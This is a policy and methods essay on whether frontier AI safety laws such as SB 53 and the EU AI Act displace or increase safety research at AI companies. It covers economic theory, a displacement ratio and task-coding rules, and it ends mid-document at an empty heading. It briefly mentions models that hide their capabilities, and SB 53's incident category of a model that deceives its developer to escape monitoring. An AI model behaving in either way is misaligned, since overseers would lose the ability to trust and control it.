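# How to tell whether regulation displaces or increases AI safety research

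## How regulation could shrink or enlarge safety research

Companies that build the most capable AI models now do part of their safety work because a law requires it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act require these developers to write safety frameworks, assess their models for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that apply from 2027. These companies also do safety research, meaning work intended to produce new knowledge about making AI systems safe, and often the same people do both the required work and the research. The legal duties might take people, money and computing power away from that research or bring more to it.

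Suppose one such company has an evaluation team of ten. The team tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and half its members are working on a new way to catch models that hide what they can do. The legal department then sends the team a list of regulatory requirements. According to a guide to the laws by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, issue a report with each new frontier model, and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of AI. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, adds a longer report to the European AI Office before a model goes on the market.

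The detection project may now stop, because its five members are the ones who understand the tests well enough to write them up. It may continue unchanged if the company hires two technical writers. Or the team may grow, gaining the posts and computing time that its head had requested without success for a year. Some of the new tasks are hard to classify. Writing the quarterly summary is compliance work, done to meet a legal duty. Designing a better test because the required assessment needs one is mixed work, because it meets the duty and may also teach somebody something new.

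### Crowding out and crowding in

The terms "crowding out" and "crowding in" come from economics, where they first described effects of government spending. When a government borrows heavily, it competes with companies for savings, which raises interest rates and makes some private investment unprofitable. Economists call this crowding out. If the spending makes private businesses more productive, for example by funding a port, private investment may grow instead, which they call crowding in.

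Later economists asked the same question about laboratories, namely whether a public dollar for research and development (R&D) replaces a private one or attracts another. David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed 35 years of statistical work. Of 33 sets of results, 11 showed public money replacing private money on balance. Replacement appeared in 9 of the 19 studies of firms or smaller units, but in only 2 of the 14 studies of whole industries or countries. David and colleagues put little weight on such counts. Their main complaint was that investigators had seldom specified which change in policy they were comparing with what. Research since then has leaned further towards the view that public money attracts private money.

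In a 1957 study of 1,564 manufacturing firms, Blank and Stigler got different results depending on which firms they compared. Across the whole sample, firms with government contracts had a smaller share of scientists working on private research. The difference almost vanished when they kept only the firms that did some R&D, and it reversed among firms with more than 5,000 employees.

A safety law is unlike a research grant, since it usually brings duties and no money, but the vocabulary carries over. Regulation crowds out safety research if the research ends up smaller than it would have been without the law, and crowds it in if the research ends up larger. The comparison is with a counterfactual, meaning the same company over the same period without the law. Last year's figure is a poor stand-in. Suppose a company had 40 safety researchers before a law and 50 a year after it, but in a booming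 industry would have reached 60 anyway. The law has then crowded out the work of ten researchers while the headcount rose. (Dividing those ten by the number of people the company added for compliance gives a displacement ratio.)

### How compliance work could displace research

Regulation could displace safety research most directly by competing for the same researchers. Few people can design a good test for dangerous capabilities, and training more takes time. David and colleagues make the general point that when the supply of researchers cannot expand freely, new public demand for them must displace some private research, unless it also produces knowledge that makes private research more worthwhile. They cite the economist Austan Goolsbee, who found that US government spending on R&D raised the pay of scientists and engineers, so part of the money went to higher wages rather than more research.

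Safety laws create demand for evaluators at every developer they cover, all at about the same time. The EU Code also calls for independent external evaluators, and from 2028 Illinois will require a yearly audit by outsiders competent in frontier model safety. The shortage of evaluators should ease over time if steady demand draws students into the field.

Managers' attention is even scarcer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described the demands on its leaders' time in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill that the governor later vetoed. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, and the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities. This is good evidence that a serious framework takes up senior people's time, but weaker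 evidence about laws, because no law required the policy and working out the first one of its kind was partly research.

People also tend to put more effort into whatever is measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expect the teacher to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the scores don't measure. In the model, each person has limited attention to divide among tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be, and the best contract can be a fixed wage.

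Compliance work, like the test score, is easy to measure. Anyone can see whether a report appeared, and under SB 53 a missing one can cost a large developer up to $1 million. No one fines a company for dropping a project that might have shown how models conceal their abilities, so managers who respond to that difference will staff the report first. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived a remedy, which is to put the easily measured tasks in one person's job and the rest in another's. For an AI company, this would mean a compliance team separate from its researchers. But the result assumes that attention to one task takes attention away from the others. That assumption is a poor fit for work that serves both compliance and research, because an evaluator who runs a required test may learn something from it.

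### How legal duties could enlarge research

A legal duty can give a safety team more bargaining power inside its own company. Signatories of the EU Code must give the people responsible for systemic risk appropriate staff, money and computing resources. METR lists similar provisions for evaluation teams, including a recommendation that they get at least twenty business days of access to a model before release. A head of evaluations can now cite the Code when asking for that time. But the provisions cover risk assessment, and a company could satisfy many of them with a well-equipped team that repeats the previous year's tests.

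Regulation could help in a second way, because those tests need replacing. Once every new model passes a test, or every one fails it, the result provides little evidence about the risk that the company has to justify to the AI Office, and somebody has to build a better test. David and colleagues describe similar effects in public R&D contracts. A contract signals future demand, and it can cover the fixed costs of test facilities and a specialised team, which makes the firm's own projects cheaper. By the same logic, between launches a company can use the computers and software it set up for a mandatory assessment to run experiments that no regulator ordered.

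Readers can also compare published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the policies of twelve companies, and a reader can quickly find where one of them is thin. The company may respond with research, or it may copy a rival's wording. But under SB 53, developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives company lawyers a reason to promise less.

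### A model in which weak rules lower safety

Regulation might even reduce total investment in safety, whatever happens to research. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a game between a generalist and a specialist in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The generalist develops a general-purpose model and decides how much to invest in its performance and its safety. The specialist, such as a company that adapts the model for hospitals, can then invest further in either or both before selling the product. The two share the revenue. Before they start, a regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist's model, for the finished product, or for both.

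Write α for performance and β for safety, with the subscript 0 for the generalist's model and 1 for the finished product. In the simplest version the players receive:

- generalist: ½(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²
- specialist: ½(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

Without a law, each player adds 0.25 of safety, and the product reaches the market at 0.5. If the regulator requires 0.4 from the specialist alone, a level the product already exceeds, the generalist can cut its own safety investment to zero, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.4 to sell anything. The generalist's share of the revenue from safety falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it saves a cost of 0.0625, so its net return rises from 0.1875 to 0.20. The specialist supplies only the required 0.4, so the law lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

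With these numbers, the generalist gains from the switch once the floor passes 0.375, and floors between 0.375 and 0.5 reduce safety. Stricter floors raise safety, up to the point where the players abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and both players would invest in both performance and safety without a law, some floor will reduce safety. In their simulations, this effect persisted when the players could negotiate the revenue split. It does not occur when the regulator targets only the generalist. Well-chosen floors for both players can raise safety and leave both better off, since each can then count on the other's contribution.

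The frontier duties in SB 53 and the EU Code fall on the developer of the general-purpose model, and in the game, regulating that developer does not backfire. The result should therefore worry people who write rules for the hospitals and banks that adapt AI more than it should worry supporters of SB 53. The game's assumptions also make it less applicable to research. It treats safety as a single number that the specialist can raise but never lower, although in practice adapting a model can weaken its safeguards. The proofs cover only one generalist and one specialist, without competitors. The regulator in the game sets a level of safety, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to produce documents and follow them. The game also doesn't distinguish research from compliance work or limit the number of people who can do either.

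### Who expects which effect

Critics of frontier AI laws mostly discuss the burden of regulation and seldom mention safety research. The essayist Rohit Krishnan comes closest to a general theory of crowding out in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Krishnan argues that compliance slows an organisation far more than its direct cost suggests, because it requires extra coordination, changes the culture and puts off recruits who dislike such work. He estimates that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, and thinks it slows the business by far more than that 2.5% share. Krishnan is concerned about the speed of AI development, but research teams also depend on quick iteration.

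Alexander replied in Strange Loop Canon's comments that he had already allowed for friction. He said testing alone might add 0.1% to the cost of training a model, and people at AI companies had suggested raising that to 1% to include complexity, staff and delay. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the cost, but still held that friction limits speed in a way no percentage captures. On the $25 billion training budget Krishnan uses, 1% is $250 million. The effect on safety research depends heavily on whether that money comes out of the training budget or the safety team's budget.

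Another commenter in the same thread, who has friends in several branches of AI research, disputed that compliance work repels researchers. The commenter said complying with the EU AI Act is mostly applied, research-like evaluation work that people are generally happy to do. Krishnan doubted that most would want to do a lot of it. If the commenter is right, much of what looks like compliance is mixed work, and the loss to research is smaller than the hours spent on it would suggest.

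Two other criticisms concern the design of the laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object to laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute. They argue that such laws would give developers a reason to keep models just under the threshold, lead regulators to audit how developers train models, and burden companies substantially without a matching gain in safety. But they also think the chief task of frontier regulation, for now, is to reduce uncertainty about the risks, which requires research. In Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, a policy analyst for the industry group Chamber of Progress complained that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". The strongest argument for this view is that a company can complete all the required documents without learning anything about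 its models.

The main argument that regulation could increase safety research is about competition. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, arguing that without it, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, likewise presented it as a way to turn voluntary commitments into a level playing field. Lawfare points to the companies that are furthest behind, such as xAI, which had been criticised for opaque safety testing. Anthropic says the law formalises its existing practices. If so, any effect, good or bad, should be larger at a company like xAI.

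In an August 2024 letter on the amended SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) counted progress in the science of reducing AI risk among the bill's benefits. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the company also welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its safety protocol. Such a link gives a developer a financial reason to find out which safety measures work, since it may have to defend its protocol after a disaster.

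In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation credits the law with letting independent experts criticise company practices. But it objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Comparing companies' frameworks will do little for research if nobody can tell which companies follow theirs.

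Anthropic warned of burdensome compliance in July 2024 and endorsed a disclosure law fourteen months later. These positions are consistent if prescriptive rules displace research and disclosure rules do not. That is an empirical claim, like the others here, and none of these writers measures how much research a law added or removed.

Regulation can increase the amount of safety research while reducing its share of all safety work, or the reverse, so anyone measuring the effect has to decide first which of the two to look at. Suppose a company has 15 safety researchers and 5 compliance staff, and after a law passes it grows to 20 of each. The research share falls from 75% to 50%, but if the company would otherwise have stayed at 15 researchers, the law increased research. A second company with the same initial staff moves all its compliance work to an outside law firm and lets three researchers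 go to pay for it. Its research share rises to 100%, while its number of researchers falls from 15 to 12.

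## Separating research from compliance work and computing displacement

Figures such as 15 researchers and 5 compliance staff depend on how research is distinguished from compliance work. An evaluator may run a required test in the morning and design a better one in the afternoon. If a company counts that person as a researcher one year and as compliance staff the next, its research appears to shrink even though the work is the same. Anyone measuring displacement therefore needs a written rule for classifying the work before collecting numbers.

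### Five criteria for research

Government statisticians face the same problem when they measure a country's R&D. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has maintained a standard definition for more than half a century. In the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), an activity counts as R&D only if it meets all five of these criteria:

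- novel: it aims at findings that are new to the company and not already in use in the industry
- creative: it pursues new concepts or ideas, not a routine change
- uncertain: at the start, nobody can say precisely what the outcome will be or how much time and money it will take
- systematic: somebody has planned and budgeted for it, and keeps records of the process and the outcome
- transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use the result or repeat the work

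Negative results count as research, and so do secret results that the company records for its own researchers. Counting secret results is useful because AI companies don't publish everything they learn.

The novelty criterion excludes copying, imitation and reverse engineering, so a developer that adopts a safeguard its rivals already use has done more safety work but no research. A law that mainly makes weaker companies catch up could therefore improve safety without leading to any more research.

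A test isn't R&D just because its result is uncertain. Nobody knows in advance how a new model will score on a biological-risk test, but the same is true of a routine blood test, which the OECD excludes from R&D. It does count a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug. More generally, it excludes routine tests, even when research staff carry them out, and routine compliance with regulations. Staff at a testing laboratory do R&D when they devise a new or substantially improved method of testing.

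### A coding rule with three classes

Coders, the people who sort the work, should classify tasks or projects rather than people or teams. For each task or project, they need to decide whether it meets all five criteria and whether a law requires it.

- Research meets all five criteria, and no law requires it.
- Compliance work fails at least one criterion, and a law requires it.
- Mixed work meets all five criteria, and a law requires it.

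A routine task that no law requires, such as answering users' complaints, stays out of all three classes.

"Requires" needs a definition too, because SB 53 rarely specifies tasks. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. But developers must follow the frameworks they publish. A task can sensibly be counted as required if dropping it would breach the law, or a framework or code that the company has to follow.

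Coders should ignore whether the company would have done the task anyway, since that belongs to the counterfactual. They should also apply the same list of duties to the years before the law. Otherwise they would count a test that a company has run voluntarily since 2023 as new compliance work from the day the law took effect.

Applied to six common tasks, the rule gives these results:

| Task | Criteria it fails | Does a law require it? | Class |
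|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability work, which investigates how a model's internal computations produce its answers | None | No | Research |
| Repeating last year's biological-risk test on a new model | Novel, creative | Yes, if the company's framework includes it | Compliance |
| Designing a new evaluation because every model now passes the old one | None | Yes, if the required assessment depends on it | Mixed |
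| Filing an incident report | Novel, creative, uncertain | Yes | Compliance |
| Investigating an incident that existing methods cannot explain | None | Not under SB 53 | Research |
| Updating the safety framework each year | Novel, creative | Yes | Compliance |

The incident report is the easiest case. SB 53, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, lists four items for the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives the deadline as fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. A company can meet that deadline without understanding why the incident happened. If engineers then spend three months finding a kind of failure that nobody had described before, they are doing what the OECD calls "feedback" R&D, which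 is research prompted by problems in a finished product.

The repeated biological-risk test is more debatable. By convention, the OECD counts the first three phases of clinical drug trials as R&D, although manufacturers have to complete them before a drug can reach the market. A developer could argue that a new model is like a new drug, so even a standard test of it is research. But rerunning a fixed set of questions looks more like product inspection, because the evaluators follow last year's procedure and learn only how one model performs. If they then study how the tested abilities grow with model size, that is a separate task and may well be research. Coders should mark the disputed tests so that someone who prefers the drug-trial comparison can reclassify them as research.

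A mixed class also has a precedent in studies of AI papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keyword lists to sort 6,442 papers into safety (44.6%), ethics (45.9%) and a mixed group (9.5%) that matched words from both lists. Keywords would work badly for separating research from compliance work, because original research may cite the EU AI Act many times and a required test report may never mention a law.

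### Checking that coders agree

Two people applying the same rule will sometimes disagree, and if they disagree often, the totals depend on who did the counting. The usual check is double coding. *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions*, a guide for researchers who study medical conversations, recommends having coders independently classify the same random sample of at least 10% of the material. They first decide which items are relevant, then sort those into categories. If they agree well enough, one of them codes the rest. In a study of AI companies, hiding the date of each task would help prevent coders who expect a law to displace research from letting that expectation affect their choices.

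Simple percentage agreement is too generous, because two people choosing at random would sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of tasks on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each class. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose coders A and B classify 100 tasks as follows:

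| | B: research | B: compliance | B: mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research | 40 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| A: compliance | 2 | 24 | 4 | 30 |
| A: mixed | 8 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 24 + 8 = 72 tasks, so pₒ is 0.72. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38, so κ is 0.34 / 0.62, or about 0.55. Researchers differ on whether that is good enough. The medical study *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* uses two scales, and 0.55 is "moderate" on one and "weak" on the other.

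Unlike the single number, the table shows where the coders disagree. Sixteen of the 28 disagreements are between research and mixed work, so the coders should rewrite that part of the rule first. Their totals are still identical because the disagreements cancel out. The displacement estimate depends only on totals, so a coder who consistently labels doubtful tasks as compliance would distort it more than one who makes random mistakes.

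Safety work seems unusually hard to classify. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, had a person and two language models sort 144 workshop papers by topic. The person's agreement with the two models was κ = 0.89 and 0.78 for fairness, but only 0.53 and 0.51 for "Machine Ethics & Safety", even though overall accuracy exceeded 90%.

Kappa also drops when one class is much more common than the others. If two coders agree on 85% of tasks and each calls half of them research, κ is 0.70. If they agree just as often but each calls 85% of the tasks research, κ is only 0.41. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) had this problem when it used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers. The study's model and a second model agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main goal of a paper, but κ was 0.46 because 77% of the papers that reached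 this stage passed. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79. Most safety staff at an AI company may be researchers, so anyone coding their work should publish the full table of agreements and disagreements along with κ.

High agreement between coders doesn't show that their definition is right. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrow definition of safety that left out general work on reliability. They call the definitions their main design decision. A company's research total depends on similar decisions, which the coders should make before they see the totals.

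### The displacement ratio

Once the work is sorted, the displacement ratio compares the research a company lost with the compliance work it added:

D = (R* − R) / (C − C*)

R and C are the observed amounts of research and compliance work, and R* and C* are what those amounts would have been without the law. The simplest unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE). Someone who spends three days a week on research and two on required reports adds 0.6 to R and 0.4 to C. C should also include compliance work by contractors and outside lawyers, since a company could otherwise lower C by outsourcing it.

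Provided the law has increased compliance work, so that C is larger than C*, D has the following meanings:

- D = 1 is full crowding out. Each added FTE of compliance work goes with the loss of one FTE of research, and the two together are no larger than they would have been.
- D between 0 and 1 is partial crowding out. The company covered some of the new work by hiring and the rest at the expense of research.
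- D = 0 means that compliance work grew and research did not change.
- D below 0 is crowding in.

D can also exceed 1, for example if a company cuts research posts to pay for compliance software as well as compliance staff.

Some work is both research and compliance. The OECD faces a similar problem with the first nuclear power station of a new type, which generates electricity and also serves as an experiment. It counts only the extra cost of the experimental part as R&D. By the same method, if a new evaluation takes ten FTEs and a standard one would have taken four, six belong in R and four in C. This split involves guesswork, so it helps to also compute D with all the mixed work in R and then with all of it in C. If D is positive in one case and negative in the other, its sign depends on how the mixed work is classified.

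Economists have found a ratio of about 1 in the paper industry. *Environmental Regulation, Investment Timing, and Technology Choice* (Gray and Shadbegian, 1997) used annual investment data from 116 American paper mills. According to the NBER's summary, *Environmental Regulation Affects Technology Choice* (1998), a mill that spent $1 million more on equipment to reduce pollution spent about $1 million less on productive investment. This result is weaker evidence about regulation than the ratio alone suggests, because it compares mills with high and low pollution spending, and the strictness of a state's rules had little or no effect on investment at existing mills.

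Mills in the study tended to make both kinds of investment in the same years, because shutting down a mill for renovation is expensive. Spending on the two therefore rose together in those years, but the economists found crowding out when they compared spending over the whole period. AI companies may similarly do much of their research and required testing around a model's launch, so D should cover at least one full release cycle.

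In the published version, Gray and Shadbegian also concluded that part of the effect came from firms moving investment to plants with less stringent requirements, so some of the investment lost at one mill went to another. Similarly, D could be close to 1 for an evaluation team but near 0 for the company if the team's researchers moved to another team and continued their research there.

### A worked example

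Suppose an AI company has 170 research staff and 30 compliance staff, all full-time, before a law takes effect, and later has 195 and 65. Supporters of the law might cite the 25 additional research staff as evidence that it increased research, while critics might cite the more than doubling of compliance staff as evidence that it displaced research.

If both groups would have grown by 10% without the law, the company would have had 187 researchers and 33 compliance staff:

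D = (187 − 195) / (65 − 33) = −8 / 32 = −0.25

The law crowded in research, by one researcher for every four people added to compliance. If both groups would have grown by 30%, the company would have had 221 and 39:

D = (221 − 195) / (65 − 39) = 26 / 26 = 1

With the same staff figures, the law has now crowded out research completely. The estimated effect changes sign at an assumed growth rate of about 14.7%, because at that rate a staff of 170 researchers would have grown to 195 without the law. In an industry growing as fast as AI, changing the assumed growth rate by a few percentage points can determine whether the law appears to displace research or increase it.

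The ratio becomes unusable when C is close to C*, because the denominator is near zero. Suppose research is five people below its counterfactual and compliance is one person above. D is then 5, which suggests that each added compliance post displaced five research posts. If the estimate of C* was too low by two people, compliance is actually one person below its counterfactual and D is −5, which looks like strong crowding in even though research is still five people short. An analyst should report R* − R and C − C* separately, and use the ratio only when the added compliance work is much larger than the likely error in estimating it.

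### Relabelling

A company may also relabel existing work without changing it. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measured such relabelling in the tax returns of firms that could get a tax cut by spending enough on R&D. Under the rules from 2008, a firm's tax rate fell from 25% to 15% if its R&D spending exceeded a threshold of between 3% and 6% of its sales, depending on the firm's size. Many firms reported R&D just above the threshold.

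Chinese accounting rules treat R&D as one part of administrative expenses, so Chen and colleagues could examine the rest separately. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the thresholds, which suggests that some firms had relabelled other costs as R&D. They fitted a model to these patterns and to firms' productivity, and estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported R&D.

An AI company might relabel evaluators as compliance staff to show a regulator that it takes the law seriously, or relabel compliance staff as researchers to impress recruits. An analyst could use the method from China and look for a drop in one group that matches a rise in the other, such as an evaluation team that loses 20 people in the same month that the compliance department gains 20. But a real transfer would change the headcounts in the same way, so the analyst also has to find out whether those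 20 people still do the same work.

Suppose that 20 of the 65 compliance staff in the example are evaluators who still do the same research under a new title. The company then really has 215 researchers and 45 compliance staff. If both groups would have grown by 30%, the research shortfall drops from 26 people to 6. The next table gives the results for four growth rates. A negative shortfall means that research is above its counterfactual.

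| Growth without the law | Research shortfall by job title | D by job title | Research shortfall by actual work | D by actual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −8 | −0.25 | −28 | −2.33 |
| 20% | 9 | 0.31 | −11 | −1.22 |
| 30% | 26 | 1.00 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 43 | 1.87 | 23 | 7.67 |

At 20% growth, correcting for relabelling turns crowding out into crowding in. At 30%, D is 1 with or without the correction, because losing 6 researchers and adding 6 compliance staff gives the same ratio as losing 26 and adding 26. A ratio of 1 can therefore describe a large loss or a trivial one. In the other rows, relabelling had pulled D towards 1, so an analyst who relies on job titles will tend to find a result closer to full crowding out than what happened. The 7.67 in the last row shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from dividing by only three added compliance staff.

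Alternatively, the 20 evaluators may have been running routine tests all along, of a kind the law now requires, and the company mislabeled them as researchers. The true starting figures would then be 150 researchers and 50 compliance staff. With 30% growth these become 195 and 65, which match the observed numbers, so the law would have had no effect. The job titles are the same in both cases, so only coding the evaluators' tasks can show which is true.

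### What each explanation predicts

Outsiders can rarely see what each employee does, so they have to infer it from several measures. The table below shows how each measure would differ from the counterfactual, rather than from the year before, under four explanations. "Relabelling" means renaming researchers as compliance staff, and "no effect" means that research is unchanged, whether or not compliance work has grown.

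| Measure | Crowding out | Crowding in | Relabelling | No effect | Pairs it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff, by job title | Lower | Higher | Lower | Same | All except crowding out and relabelling |
| Compliance staff, by job title | Higher | Higher | Higher | Same or higher | None |
| Research publications | Lower, after a delay | Higher, after a delay | Same | Same | All except relabelling and no effect |
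| Research job openings | Lower | Higher | Same | Same | All except relabelling and no effect |
| Research budget, as the company reports it | Lower | Higher | Lower | Same | All except crowding out and relabelling |
| Computing power used for research | Lower | Higher | Same | Same | All except relabelling and no effect |

After a law passes, people are most likely to notice a rise in compliance staff, but that rise doesn't distinguish between the four explanations. Job titles and reported budgets change when a company relabels its staff, while publications and computing use should not, so an analyst needs at least one measure from each pair. If fewer people have research titles than would have without the law, but publications and computing use are no lower, relabelling is the likely cause. If all three are lower, crowding out is more likely.

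Real data will fit these predictions less neatly. A company that moves existing researchers to compliance work may advertise as many research jobs as before, and one that changes its staff's job titles may change the titles of its vacancies too. Lawyers may delay papers while the research continues. The analyst also has to subtract the computing power used for required tests.

Several explanations can also be true at once. In the example with 30% growth, the company relabelled 20 researchers and lost 6 to crowding out. The number of staff with research job titles would be 12% below the counterfactual, but the real loss is less than 3%. If publications fell in proportion, a company that would have published 100 safety papers in a year would publish 97, a difference too small to distinguish from normal year-to-year variation.

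## Which companies are bound, and from what date

Comparing research before and after a law requires a date for the law and a list of the companies it binds. Both are hard to determine because each law has several dates, and California and the EU set different thresholds for which companies are bound.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

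The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations crosses the threshold if its developer adds 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory owned by a big corporation is a large developer. The list can change every January. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the heavier duties on 1 January 2027, and a list from a year earlier would have it in the wrong group.

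Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and tell the employees who handle such risks about their rights as whistleblowers. Incidents are defined narrowly and include, for example, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test to escape monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. These duties probably create little work in most years.

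Large developers have many more duties. Their safety frameworks must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments and results. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and send monthly updates to anyone who raises one. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

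OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly exceed both thresholds, and Meta and xAI probably do. But SB 53 doesn't provide for an official list, and in November 2026 *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues) still described which companies to cover as one of California's choices in implementing the law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. Until there is an official list, analysts should publish their own and check whether their results change when they leave out the companies they are unsure about.

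### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The threshold is a tenth of California's and has no revenue condition. A developer whose largest model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train therefore has safety duties in the EU but none under the American state laws.

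These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, including by fines, on 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer that released one model in June 2025 and another that September therefore had to comply at once for the second but has until August 2027 for the first. Since developers replace their models often, most of the required work so far has probably concerned new ones.

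The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list. TechInformed noted that the early list included no companies based in China.

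Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The list of signatories also changes. The European Commission's list had 28 full signatories in a copy from April 2026 and 21 in a copy from September. Eight names were gone and one was new, but the leading developers were the same.

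This list doesn't match the set of companies that a study of safety research should count as bound. Meta must obey the Act whether or not it signs the Code, though it can choose how to comply. Many signatories probably have no model above the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter doesn't apply to them. xAI belongs with the full signatories in such a study because it accepted the only chapter that concerns safety work.

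### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the original and uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. Even specialists can confuse the two versions. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that New York's law applies only above $100 million in compute costs and sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 victims. The amended text has no cost condition and, like California's law, sets the catastrophe threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

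A company that already complies with SB 53 will have few new tasks in New York. It must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, file an ownership disclosure statement every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Davis Polk points out that New York's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so the workload may grow.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework begins a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists transparency reports among the duties that start in 2028. But the Act gives no separate date for them, which suggests they are due from 2027, like incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use.

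Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Auditors must have access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's compliance and internal controls. Company staff will have to assemble records, answer the auditors' questions and publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Most of this is compliance work under the coding rule, because the audit checks whether the company has met its duties and need not produce new knowledge about models.

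Illinois will also publish the names of large developers that have filed disclosure statements, and PolicyRisk describes a similar list in New York. From 2027, researchers should be able to check their own lists of companies against these. Because both states use California's thresholds, the official lists will also help identify the companies bound by SB 53.

### Why no single date is clean

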